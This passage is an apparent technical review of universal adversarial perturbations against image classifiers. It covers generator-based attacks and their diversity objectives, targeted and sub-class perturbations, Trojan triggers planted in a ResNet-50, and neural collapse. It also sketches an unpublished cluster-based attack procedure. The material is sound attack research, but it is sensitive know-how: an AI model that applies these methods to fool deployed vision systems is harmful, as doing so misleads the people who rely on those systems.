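The training loss has two parts. Let $c$ be the label that the classifier gives to the clean image and $q'_c$ the probability it still gives to $c$ after the perturbation. The fooling loss is

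$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c).$$

The loss is about 2.3 when the classifier gives the original label a probability of 90 per cent, and about 0.1 when that probability is 10 per cent. It does not favour any particular wrong label.

With the fooling loss alone, the generator could ignore $z$ and output the same strong perturbation every time, much as the generator in *PrivMark* did. Mopuri and colleagues therefore added a diversity objective,

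$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f^i(x_n+\delta_n),\,f^i(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big),$$

where $f^i$ is the classifier's output at layer $i$, $B$ is the batch size, $\delta_{n'}$ is another perturbation from the same batch and $d$ is a distance. The formula allows any layer, but in practice they used the softmax probabilities and the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. A training step runs as follows:

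1. The generator turns $B$ random vectors into $B$ perturbations, and the program adds one to each of $B$ photographs.
2. The program shuffles the perturbations so that every photograph gets a different one, and adds them to the clean photographs again.
3. The classifier processes the clean photographs and both perturbed batches.
4. The clean labels and the first perturbed batch give the fooling loss, and the two perturbed batches give the diversity objective.
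5. The generator's weights change so as to reduce $L_f+\lambda L_d$, with $\lambda=1$.

Although the fooling and diversity objectives have equal weights, the diversity objective can lower the loss by at most 1 per image, because the cosine distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 1. The fooling loss has no upper limit, so fooling the classifier matters most while the original labels are still very probable. Once they have become improbable, there is more to gain from diversity.

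### How much do NAG's perturbations differ?

Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 photographs. They drew 100 perturbations from each generator and tested them on 50,000 validation images.

| Classifier | Mean fooling rate of 100 NAG perturbations (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Fooling rate of the 2017 algorithm (%) |
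|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1 | 1.8 | 93.7 |
| CaffeNet | 96.4 | 1.6 | 93.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4 | 1.6 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 77.6 | 2.8 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 83.8 | 2.5 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6 | 2.7 | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2 | 2.7 | 84.0 |

If a generator had ignored its random input, all 100 perturbations would have been identical and the standard deviation of their fooling rates would have been zero. It was not zero, so the perturbations differ, but the table doesn't show by how much, because very different patterns can have similar fooling rates. Fooling rates often varied more on classifiers that the generator had not trained against. For example, ten perturbations made for VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on 52.9 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

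Mopuri and colleagues chose ten random inputs for the sake of variety. They also tried larger vectors, for example with 50 or 100 values, and got very similar fooling rates but saw less visual variety. They report no measurement of this variety and don't explain the difference. One might have expected less variety with ten inputs, because they restrict the generator to a family of patterns with ten adjustable settings.

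They also moved from one random input vector to another in steps of a tenth, using the generator for ResNet-152. The pattern changed gradually and the fooling rate stayed between 87.25 and 88.17 per cent. They take this to confirm that the generator has faithfully captured the distribution of universal perturbations. But a network's output normally changes gradually when its input does, and every vector between the two lies in the range the generator trained on. The fooling rate would also stay steady if the patterns barely differed, so the evidence for variety along the path is the row of pictures.

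In another experiment, Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against all seven classifiers at once, with a fooling loss and a diversity objective for each classifier. Ten of its perturbations had an average fooling rate of 80.1 per cent. They wanted this generator to produce varied perturbations too, but did not report how varied its outputs were.

The only number they give for diversity is the label count described earlier. They count 257 labels, compared with 173 for the 2017 algorithm, and report this as 48.6 per cent higher diversity. The most common labels were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan.

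### Different labels or different patterns?

*Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, from the same group, describes a similar generator for attackers who have no photographs. It uses "class impressions" instead, which are images optimised from random noise until the classifier confidently assigns them to a chosen class. The researchers made ten for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained the generator on them with the same two equally weighted loss terms, one based on softmax probabilities and the other on cosine distance. Fooling rates on six classifiers ranged from 60.7 to 92.4 per cent.

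The 22.5 per cent higher diversity they report on VGG-F also refers to the number of labels predicted. For ten random perturbations from the generator, 95 per cent of the predictions fell on 212 labels, compared with 173 for the 2017 algorithm. The researchers did not measure how much the perturbations themselves differ, although they show pictures in which the patterns vary.

Both papers credit the diversity term with the higher count, but neither reports a generator trained without it. The 2017 algorithm is a poor substitute for that control because it has no generator and uses a different loss and optimiser. The counts for the two generators differ by 45 labels, although both used the same kind of diversity term with the same weight. That is more than the 39 labels that separate the class-impression generator from the 2017 algorithm. Something else, perhaps the training images, evidently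 changes the count by at least as much as the researchers attribute to the diversity term.

Label variety, the spread of labels that a set of perturbations produces, is also distinct from pattern variety, the differences between the perturbations' motifs. A generator can increase one without the other. Suppose all its perturbations share a texture that makes the original label improbable, and each adds its own faint pattern that determines which wrong label the classifier predicts. If the shared texture makes up 90 per cent of each perturbation's squared length, and the faint patterns are orthogonal to it and to each other, any two perturbations have a pixel cosine of 0.9. The diversity objective could then be close to its optimum even though the perturbations look nearly the same.

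In the opposite case, one perturbation shows cat heads and another shows stripes, but both make the classifier label every image "feline" with near-total confidence. Because the softmax outputs are the same, the diversity objective treats the two perturbations as duplicates.

### A generator without a diversity term

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained generators that they call universal adversarial networks. These take a random vector of 100 values, and their loss does not reward differences between outputs. For an untargeted attack it is

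$$\max\Big\{\log f_{c}(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq c}\log f_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\alpha\|\delta\|_p,$$

where $f_i$ here stands for the probability of class $i$ and $c$ is the label of the clean image. The first part falls as some other class overtakes $c$, and stops falling once that class leads by a margin of $\kappa$, which Hayes and Danezis set to zero. The second part keeps the perturbation small.

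They compared the generated patterns directly, which the NAG paper did not. At successive stages of training against VGG-19 on ImageNet, they fed the generator two different random vectors and measured the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the two resulting patterns, as well as their structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows at the same position in two images and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM of the pairs was low at first and rose during training but never exceeded 0.8, while the squared difference kept increasing.

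Hayes and Danezis call this structural similarity high, but conclude that the network has learned several distinct perturbations. The SSIM result is more informative than the squared difference, which quadruples when both patterns double in strength, even though their cosine stays the same. SSIM compares matching positions, so a high score means that the two patterns have similar structures in the same places. Pairs from this generator may therefore be more alike than the separately computed GoogLeNet perturbations, whose pixel cosines stayed below 0.1, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

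The generator's design could explain part of this. Its last layer normally adds a fixed pattern, its bias, to every output. If training puts much of the effective pattern in the bias, all outputs share it, and the random input changes only the rest.

Hayes and Danezis also trained generators on a single fixed random vector, so that each had to produce only one perturbation. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the results were within one percentage point of those with changing vectors. They conclude that producing several perturbations does not make the attack less accurate, but this result would be expected if those perturbations are very similar.

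No direct comparison with NAG exists to show what its diversity term adds. Hayes and Danezis could not obtain NAG's code at the time and could not reproduce its results. The published success rates are close for VGG-19 (84.6 per cent for their generator and 83.8 for NAG), and NAG's is higher for GoogLeNet (90.4 against 80.9). The diversity term therefore does not obviously lower the success rate, but these figures come from separate experiments and do not measure variety.

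### What happens when the target class is fixed?

The survey by Weng and colleagues lists both NAG and the class-impression generator as untargeted. Replacing the fooling loss with the targeted cross-entropy loss would make either one targeted, but the softmax-based diversity objective would then work against the attack.

Suppose that two perturbations each give the target class a probability of at least $p$ on the same photograph. The softmax outputs are furthest apart when both probabilities are exactly $p$ and each perturbation puts all the remaining probability on one other label, a different one for each. The cosine distance between them is then

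$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

| Minimum probability of the target class | Largest possible cosine distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The distance can reach 1 without a target, but it can't exceed 0.012 when the target class has a probability of 0.9. The diversity objective can therefore increase it by almost nothing unless the target class becomes less probable. Even that small increase comes from varying the runner-up labels, which doesn't require new motifs. So the label counts for NAG and the class-impression generator are no evidence that either method would find varied patterns for "feline".

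Applying the diversity objective at an earlier layer would remove the conflict with the target label, but perturbations could again satisfy the objective by moving a motif instead of changing it. A generator such as NAG may make moving even easier. Its deconvolution layers use the same weights at every position, so once they can produce a cat's head in one place, they can produce it elsewhere if the dense layer activates a different part of the grid. The layers would have to learn to produce a new motif.

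Hayes and Danezis trained generators for fixed target classes, with a loss that falls until the target class has the highest probability. For ImageNet, they picked three classes at random. The attack succeeded 51 to 73 per cent of the time for "golf ball", 48 to 69 per cent for "broccoli" and 45 to 59 per cent for "stone wall", depending on the classifier. They observed that the perturbations resembled the structure of the target class, with a golf-ball pattern clearly visible in those for "golf ball".

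They show one perturbation per class and classifier, and their similarity scores come from the untargeted generators. This leaves open whether another random vector would give a different golf-ball pattern. The main part of the loss stops at zero once the classifier predicts the target class, so the perturbations have some freedom to differ. The penalty on size probably reduces that freedom, since it favours the weakest pattern that works.

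Weng and colleagues give better evidence on variation within one target class, though they compared losses rather than random starts. They optimised perturbations for "goose" without a generator, using three different losses. All three patterns looked very similar, with the goose-like texture mostly near the borders of the image. The researchers also fed perturbations made for ResNet-50 into another network, DenseNet-121, and compared the logits. The logits for the cross-entropy perturbation had Pearson correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 with those for the other two losses when the perturbations were trained on ImageNet photographs.

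The shared target class alone does not explain these high correlations, because perturbations made for ResNet-50 correlated much less with those made for VGG-19, though both targeted "goose". Changing the loss thus seems to bring little variety when the attacked network stays the same. But the optimisation procedure that Weng and colleagues describe starts every run from a blank perturbation, which may have made the patterns, especially their layout, more alike than different starting points would have.

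Weng and colleagues also trained generators for "goose" that take a photograph as input and produce a separate perturbation for each one. The goose-like texture tended to appear in parts of the background with little detail, so its position varied with the photograph. This is again a change in spatial arrangement, and they do not report whether the motifs also changed.

Class impressions suggest that a single class can allow more varied patterns when the constraints are looser. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* shows several impressions for "squirrel monkey", each optimised from different random noise, and says they have different visual patterns relevant to the class. But unlike a universal perturbation, a class impression has no size limit and does not have to override a photograph. The researchers also applied random rotations, crops and colour changes during optimisation, and stopped each run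 at a random confidence between 55 and 99 per cent. Any of these could have produced the differences, and the only evidence is pictures.

### Generators of adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture that replaces part of an image, so it can be as vivid as the attacker likes. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) Trojaned a ResNet-50 by training it to respond to 12 hidden triggers. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the image made it predict "bullfrog", and a fork made it predict "cicada". Knowing the target class for each trigger, they used a generator to try to produce patches that would reveal the trigger to a person.

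An earlier method from some of the same researchers adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until it outputs one patch that works. In the new version, Casper and colleagues fine-tune the generator's weights instead, so that it can produce a range of patches for the target class from different random inputs. They describe no diversity term, so the variety must come from the random inputs and from what the generator retains from its earlier training on images. This is a better starting point than NAG's, whose generator starts with random weights and has never learned to draw different objects.

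Casper and colleagues report that the fine-tuned generator's patches look distinct from those of the earlier method, but they give no similarity scores for patches from the same generator. They made 100 patches per trigger and kept the ten with the lowest loss, which may reduce variety. For example, if half of the patches showed forks and half stripes, and every fork patch had a slightly lower loss, all ten would show forks.

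The experiment tested whether people could recognise the planted trigger. For each of nine methods, 100 participants looked at the images and chose from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Both versions of the generator method were among the best on average, but participants were right no more than half the time with any single method. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall result, but the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues suggest that different methods favour different kinds of features, so combining them gives a more complete view.

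A high score does not require variety. Ten almost identical pictures of a fork would reveal a fork trigger very well, and ten different motifs might confuse the participants. The test suits finding one known trigger, but it can't show whether a generator finds several ways to produce one label.

Another method in the same paper searches for natural images that work as patches. It compares 265,457 candidates with ten synthetic patches, using activations from the classifier's final pooling layer, then selects the 300 most similar and keeps the ten that work best. Before the comparison, each feature gets a weight of one minus its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the ten synthetic patches, or zero if that would be negative. A feature that is equally active in some patches and absent from the rest therefore counts only if it appears in at least six of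 the ten. If five patches showed cats and five showed children, the search would ignore every feature found in only one of the groups.

The resulting natural patches often shared a clear theme, such as red or orange cars that made the classifier predict "fiddler crab", though this weighting is partly responsible for such themes. Casper and colleagues also used the method to repeat nine attacks that researchers, including Casper himself, had designed by hand in earlier work. They found successful patches for all nine. The patches' features were mostly similar to the known ones, but the earlier work had missed some of them. So a target class can have more than one effective motif, at least for vivid patches and, in most of these attacks, for photographs of one particular class.

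### Does evolutionary search keep a varied population?

Evolutionary algorithms work on many candidate solutions at once, so they might seem a natural source of varied perturbations. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used a population of 50. Each member is a complete perturbation, and its fitness is

$$\Gamma(\delta)-\lambda\max(0,\|\delta\|-\varepsilon),$$

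where $\Gamma$ measures how often the classifier makes mistakes on the perturbed images. The limit $\varepsilon$ shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later, so the early generations are under more pressure to make the perturbations fainter, and the later ones can concentrate on causing more mistakes.

In every generation, the algorithm draws small random groups from the population and makes the fittest member of each group a parent. A child takes each pixel value from one of its two parents with equal probability, and mutation replaces a few values with random ones. The algorithm evaluates the members on a batch of 64 images, which it replaces every four generations.

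Wang and colleagues' attack is untargeted, and they report only one winning perturbation. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, it lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8 to 40.6 per cent and ResNet-50's from 76.1 to 30.9 per cent. They do not compare the members of the final population with one another, or the winners from separate runs.

The fitness formula doesn't reward members for differing from each other, and inheritance makes them more alike. If the algorithm picked parents at random and there were no mutations, two members would have a 1 in 50 chance in each generation of inheriting a given pixel value from the same parent. By a rough calculation, after 64 generations about 73 per cent of the pixel values in any two members would come from the same member of the original population. Preferring the fittest parents speeds this up. Mutation counteracts it only slowly, because it affects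 at most 0.3 per cent of the values per generation.

Wang and colleagues switched off elitism, the rule that carries the best member over to the next generation unchanged, because it had kept a strong but overly visible perturbation as the best member. Without elitism, new perturbations replace old ones more easily, but nothing keeps different ones in the population together. Other evolutionary algorithms maintain variety through fitness sharing, which lowers a member's score when many others are similar to it. For universal perturbations, fitness sharing would require a measure of similarity. With pixel distances, shifted copies of one pattern could count as different and fill the population.

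## Does splitting the target class into sub-classes produce distinct patterns?

Splitting the target class into sub-classes seems to produce distinct patterns, though the evidence is one published row of pictures. Park and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish six kinds of bird, computed a perturbation for each kind, and got patterns that a person can tell apart. But this required a classifier trained on finer labels, and they left open whether a network that has only learned "bird" could give the same variety. Other research suggests that such a network keeps some information about sub-classes, though perhaps not in a form that helps an attacker.

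### The sub-class experiment

The new classifier had 60 outputs, one for each original ImageNet class in ImageNet-M10. Park and colleagues computed ℓ2 universal perturbations for the sub-classes and showed the six for birds. In these, they point out the outline of a chicken, the neck of an ostrich and the distinctive colours of several species. They call targeting sub-classes an effective way to increase diversity, whereas the orthogonality penalty had mostly rearranged the same motifs.

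The ostrich's position is consistent with the pictures following ImageNet's class order. If they do, the chicken's outline is in the pattern for "hen", and the colours are in those for the ostrich, the brambling and the goldfinch. The caption has no specific description for "cock" or "house finch". Cocks and hens belong to the same species, so it would be useful to know how much their patterns differ.

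Park and colleagues do not report similarity scores or attack success rates for the six perturbations, or the accuracy of the 60-output classifier. A different attack has worked with a single kind of bird as its target. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that a perturbation produced by a generator made an ImageNet classifier label 74.65 per cent of validation images "hen".

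### Was it the model or the target?

The network had learned from finer labels, so it may have had better detectors for ostrich necks and finch plumage. The attacker also targeted a particular kind of bird instead of any bird. Either change could have produced the variety, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

| Labels used in training | Target: the whole super-class | Target: one sub-class |
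|---|---|---|
| 10 super-classes | Repeated runs look alike (shown for "feline") | Not tested |
| 60 sub-classes | Not tested | Patterns look distinct (shown for birds) |

The two tested conditions also show different animals, so part of the contrast could come from birds being more varied than cats.

There is a good reason to think that the target matters. Suppose that the logit of each kind of bird $s$ is $b+u_s$, where $b$ is evidence for birds in general and $u_s$ is evidence for that kind only. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the target kind and $P$ the total probability of all six kinds. The cross-entropy loss then changes at the rates

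$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=-(1-P),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u_t}=-(1-p_t).$$

If the six kinds of bird together have a probability of 0.95 and "ostrich" has 0.30, more evidence for ostriches lowers the loss 14 times as fast as the same amount of evidence for birds in general. The perturbation therefore has to contain something other birds lack. If the classifier has a single "bird" output, either kind of evidence lowers the loss.

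The untested condition with 60 outputs would be easy to run by targeting "any bird" on that network and minimising $-\log P$ from several starting points. If some runs produced ostriches and others finches, training on finer classes would be enough to give variety. If all runs produced the same bird, the narrower target would be the more likely cause.

Several runs for "ostrich" alone would also help show whether a single sub-class can produce different patterns. Perturbations for trucks and dogs already looked different from each other, so six different patterns for six targets may only repeat this at a finer level. Every run for a given sub-class could still find the same pattern.

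Someone attacking the original ten-output network would also need the six patterns to work on it. They may not, because Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer much less well than ordinary ones, even to another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start.

### Does a coarse label erase the sub-classes?

Neural collapse, the tendency of a class's final-layer activations to become nearly the same late in training, suggests that it might. *Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space* (2026) lists three changes that accompany it, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020:

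1. the class means become equally distant from their common centre and spread out as evenly as possible;
2. the weights of the last linear layer line up with the class means;
3. the network in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

If the collapse were complete, an ostrich and a goldfinch both labeled "bird" would have the same final representation, and no method could use it to separate them.

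Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels and measured the collapse with

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac1C\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of the activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the spread of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. The ratio fell towards zero, as neural collapse predicts. Yet images from the same original class remained closer to each other than to images from the class merged with it.

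To see how much information remained, the researchers projected the activations onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together, and used k-means clustering to divide each pair into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the groups. Using the matching of groups to classes that gave the highest accuracy, the classifier scored over 93 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clustering used no information about the original classes except their number.

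A class can contain clearly separate groups even when the variance within classes is small relative to the variance between them. Suppose that two class means are 10 units apart, and each class consists of two groups whose centres are 0.2 apart, with a typical scatter of 0.02 around each centre. The variance within classes is then only about 0.04 per cent of the variance between them, but the distance between the two group centres in each class is ten times the typical scatter, so the groups are easy to separate.

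However, cats and ships have little in common, whereas the kinds of bird in ImageNet-M10 are similar. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official super-classes of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, the sub-classes separated only partly. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. Classes merged at random separated much better.

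By analogy, a network trained on "bird" might separate ostriches from finches but confuse one finch species with another. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) groups the brambling, goldfinch and house finch together as passerine birds in its ImageNet hierarchy. The network might therefore separate birds into two or three groups instead of six.

Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. ResNet-18, which Park and colleagues used in their main experiments, is therefore a reasonable candidate.

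Its representations may also have collapsed less than those in the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports only moderate convergence towards neural collapse on ImageNet, and none on the validation images. A ResNet-152 trained with random horizontal flips neither reached perfect training accuracy nor showed the effect. Park and colleagues also used standard data augmentation but did not measure collapse.

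Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained an AlexNet on ImageNet classes merged into 127 natural, coarser classes. They then tested whether an image's nearest neighbours in the network's activations belonged to the same fine class. Accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on the fine classes. But many of the 127 classes are much narrower than "bird", and 65 of them are original ImageNet classes, so a network trained on ten super-classes could retain less fine-class structure.

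### Information that the classifier barely uses

Sub-classes found in the activations may not lead to distinct perturbations. Clustering can separate sub-classes by tiny differences, as long as those differences are consistent. But a perturbation for "bird" has to raise the "bird" logit, and a feature that separates ostriches from finches may contribute little to that logit.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, some patches of an image contain a feature common to the whole super-class, about as many contain a feature of the sub-class, and the rest are noise. A small convolutional network learns to tell two super-classes apart, each with $k$ sub-classes.

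The common feature appears in images of every sub-class, but each sub-class feature appears in only one in $k$ of the target class's images. The network's detectors for sub-class features therefore grow about $k$ times more slowly. Once the common feature is enough to classify the training images, the loss is small, so the weaker detectors hardly catch up. Training with sub-class labels removes this disadvantage because both features are then equally frequent within each class.

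This may also explain why runs for one target class look alike. With six sub-classes, the common feature would have roughly six times the effect of any sub-class feature, so every run would favour it. The theorem assumes many sub-classes, so the factor of six is only a rough estimate. In a real network the common feature might be a beak for birds or a face for cats, but nobody has tested this on universal perturbations.

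Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a network trained on coarse labels does give different sub-classes separate representations, which seems to contradict this result. But the two theorems make different assumptions about the data. In Yang and colleagues' data, the sub-classes share only their label, so the network has to learn each one. Hong and colleagues include a feature common to the sub-classes, so the network doesn't need to. Birds are probably closer to Hong and colleagues' case, and pairs such as cat and ship to Yang and colleagues'.

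Hong and colleagues' experiments agree with their theory but do not test it directly. On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, they pretrained ResNets on labels of varying fineness and then trained them on 11 super-classes. Pretraining on moderately fine biological labels led to fewer super-class errors than training on the super-classes alone, but pretraining on extremely fine labels did not help. They measured accuracy, not how strongly a coarse-trained network responds to the features of a sub-class.

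### Starting from different kinds of image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune developed a way to find different patterns for one output without retraining the network. They reasoned that a "bell pepper" output has to respond to green peppers, red peppers and sliced ones, and that ordinary feature visualisation mixes these types in one picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), they first divide a class's training images into types, and then make a picture for each:

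1. They run about 1,300 training images of the class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
2. They reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE.
3. They find ten clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, they average the pixels of the 15 images nearest its centre.
5. They start from this blurry average and optimise the image to raise the class output, with additional terms that keep it smooth and natural-looking.

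The results varied far more than changes of position could explain. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the outside of the building at night. For "grocery store", some showed shelves of produce and one showed a shopfront. CaffeNet had learned from one label per class, so these differences did not require sub-class labels. A few "grocery store" images varied too much to be useful to an attacker, because CaffeNet scored them higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for the intended class.

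Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Erhan and colleagues (2009), in which random starting points usually led to the same final picture, much as Park and colleagues saw with universal perturbations. Nguyen and colleagues got different pictures when they started from the clusters instead.

The starting image did not always determine the result. An average of stuffed-pepper images led to a whole pepper, perhaps because the network gives little weight to the stuffing. For one hidden neuron, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand, and the evidence for variety is again visual.

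Starting from cluster averages would probably work less well for universal perturbations than for feature visualisation, where the averages set the colours and layout. One would have to scale the averages down to an ℓ2 norm of at most 6. Training would then take about 3,000 steps (five passes over the around 78,000 training images in ImageNet-M10, in batches of 128), and the first few could already overwrite the starting pattern.

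### Using clusters as targets

The clusters would have a more lasting effect as part of the objective. The following procedure is a sketch, not a published method:

1. Run the "bird" training images through the ten-output network and record the 512 averages from its final pooling step.
2. Divide the images into clusters.
3. Freeze the network up to this point and train a new linear layer with a separate output for each bird cluster, alongside the nine other super-classes.
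4. Compute a universal perturbation for each cluster output, using the usual targeted loss.
5. Add the perturbations to test images and count how many the original network classifies as "bird".

Moving a motif would do little to meet these targets, because the 512 averages discard position. The procedure would also fill the empty cell for the ten-label network in the table above, since only the target changes. If the procedure failed, repeating it with the true sub-class labels instead of the clusters would show whether the cause was poor clustering or the network's features.

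The perturbations could still be almost identical. In the numerical example of collapse, classes were 10 units apart, while groups within a class were only 0.2 apart. The new linear layer could amplify this small difference, so each perturbation might be mostly the same bird motif plus a faint adjustment that selects the cluster. Clusters may also follow the background or the number of birds instead of the species.

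A stronger reward for reaching a particular cluster would make the patterns differ more but raise the target logit less. Suppose that the network has a common bird feature $c$, a neck feature $n$ and a plumage feature $q$, and that its "bird" logit is $6c+n+q$. Suppose also that an attacker under an ℓ2 limit can raise each feature independently, and that each needs the same size of perturbation for the same increase. To get an ostrich pattern, the attacker maximises the logit plus $\lambda(n-q)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the reward. To get a finch pattern, the attacker maximises the logit plus $\lambda(q-n)$.

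| Weight λ | Cosine between the two patterns | Gain in the "bird" logit, relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 82% |
| 6 | −0.31 | 59% |

In this invented example, moderate variety reduces the gain in the logit by 18 per cent. Whether an attack would still succeed after that reduction depends on how far its perturbations exceed what is needed to change the label.

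Another option is to train a new classifier with the clusters as labels. *FGDCC* (2025) clusters the images within each plant species and trains further classifiers to predict the clusters. Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues add a self-supervised loss that helps the network distinguish individual images in *Grafit: Learning fine-grained image representations with coarse labels*. Either approach could avoid the need for sub-class labels, but the attacker would then be studying a different network from the one that produced the repetitive patterns.

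### Has anyone tried it?

An arXiv search found no papers on universal perturbations with cluster-based targets. It returned only papers from 2017 to 2022, and no separate search covered 2025 and 2026, so recent work may exist.

The closest methods divide the images under attack rather than the target class. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) computes one perturbation that fools the network on chosen classes and has limited influence on the rest. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) sends images from one or several chosen classes to a single target class. In their targeted attack, Ye and colleagues move the final-layer activations away from those of the clean image while aiming for the whole target class. Replacing the loss term that moves the activations away with one that favours a particular cluster would be a fairly small change.

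## Does a more varied set of perturbations teach or protect a model better?

When researchers trained new networks on universal perturbations to see what the networks could learn from them, more variety made little difference. Training a network on several perturbations has sometimes protected it better than training on one, but it seems to matter more that the perturbations are updated as the network changes. None of these experiments measured how similar the perturbations were to each other.

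### What a network can learn from perturbations alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but are so fragile that a small perturbation can reverse them. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

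$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

Suppose a feature averages 1 on cats and −1 on dogs. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.3, its average stays positive on cats and negative on dogs, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 3, its average on cats can fall to −2, so it is useful but non-robust.

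To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations predict the labels:

1. For each training image, choose a target class at random.
2. Compute a perturbation that makes an existing classifier predict this class, and add it to the image.
3. Replace the correct label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

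A photograph of a dog may now have the label "truck". The dog gives no information about the label, because the target classes are random. If the new network still recognises trucks in ordinary photographs, the perturbations must have contained something that real trucks also have.

Park and colleagues ran this test with both image-specific and universal perturbations. A universal perturbation fails on some images, so they kept only the images on which it worked and reduced the image-specific dataset to match. They trained each network with several combinations of settings and reported the highest test accuracy.

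| Dataset and size limit | Test accuracy after training on image-specific perturbations (%) | Test accuracy after training on universal perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞ | 78.7 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the universal perturbations contain some useful information, but not much. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with random, fixed features reaches more than 30 per cent. A network can learn a lot from faint regularities that people do not notice, which may be why it learns less about cats from patterns with recognisable cat heads than from patterns that look like noise.

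### Is the signal really non-robust?

Because the accuracy is so low, the signal might come from robust features after all. A small perturbation can make an image of a dog very slightly more truck-like in ways a person would recognise. Over thousands of images, a new network could learn from this correlation, an effect known as robust feature leakage.

In one check for leakage on the ℓ∞ dataset, Park and colleagues shifted all the labels by one class instead of choosing targets at random, so that every dog, for example, had the label "bird". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then misclassify ordinary dogs as birds. Test accuracy still reached 19.1 per cent, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that outweighed the misleading content.

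They also took fixed features from existing networks and trained only a linear classifier on the perturbed images. Features from an ordinary ResNet-18 gave 36.9 per cent, and features from another with a different random start gave 35.0. Features from an adversarially trained network, which should be mostly robust, gave 22.3 per cent. Park and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs but can't explain the whole signal. But 22.3 per cent is not far below the 26.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch, so leakage could account for a good part of the signal.

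Amplifying a finished perturbation provides further evidence against leakage. Like the crops described earlier, a whole universal perturbation computed for an ordinary network had no effect on an adversarially trained one at any strength. A much larger perturbation, computed on the adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 norm of 30, fooled both. The adversarially trained network therefore responds to some universal patterns, but not to those computed for ordinary networks.

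A weak signal might also mean that some perturbations barely use features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred much less well between networks than their image-specific ones. This would make sense if the universal ones were partly bugs, but the relabelling test can't distinguish bugs from features that generalise badly.

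### Does the signal grow with more variety?

Park and colleagues repeated the ℓ2 test with perturbations computed over base sets of different sizes.

| Images in the base set ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

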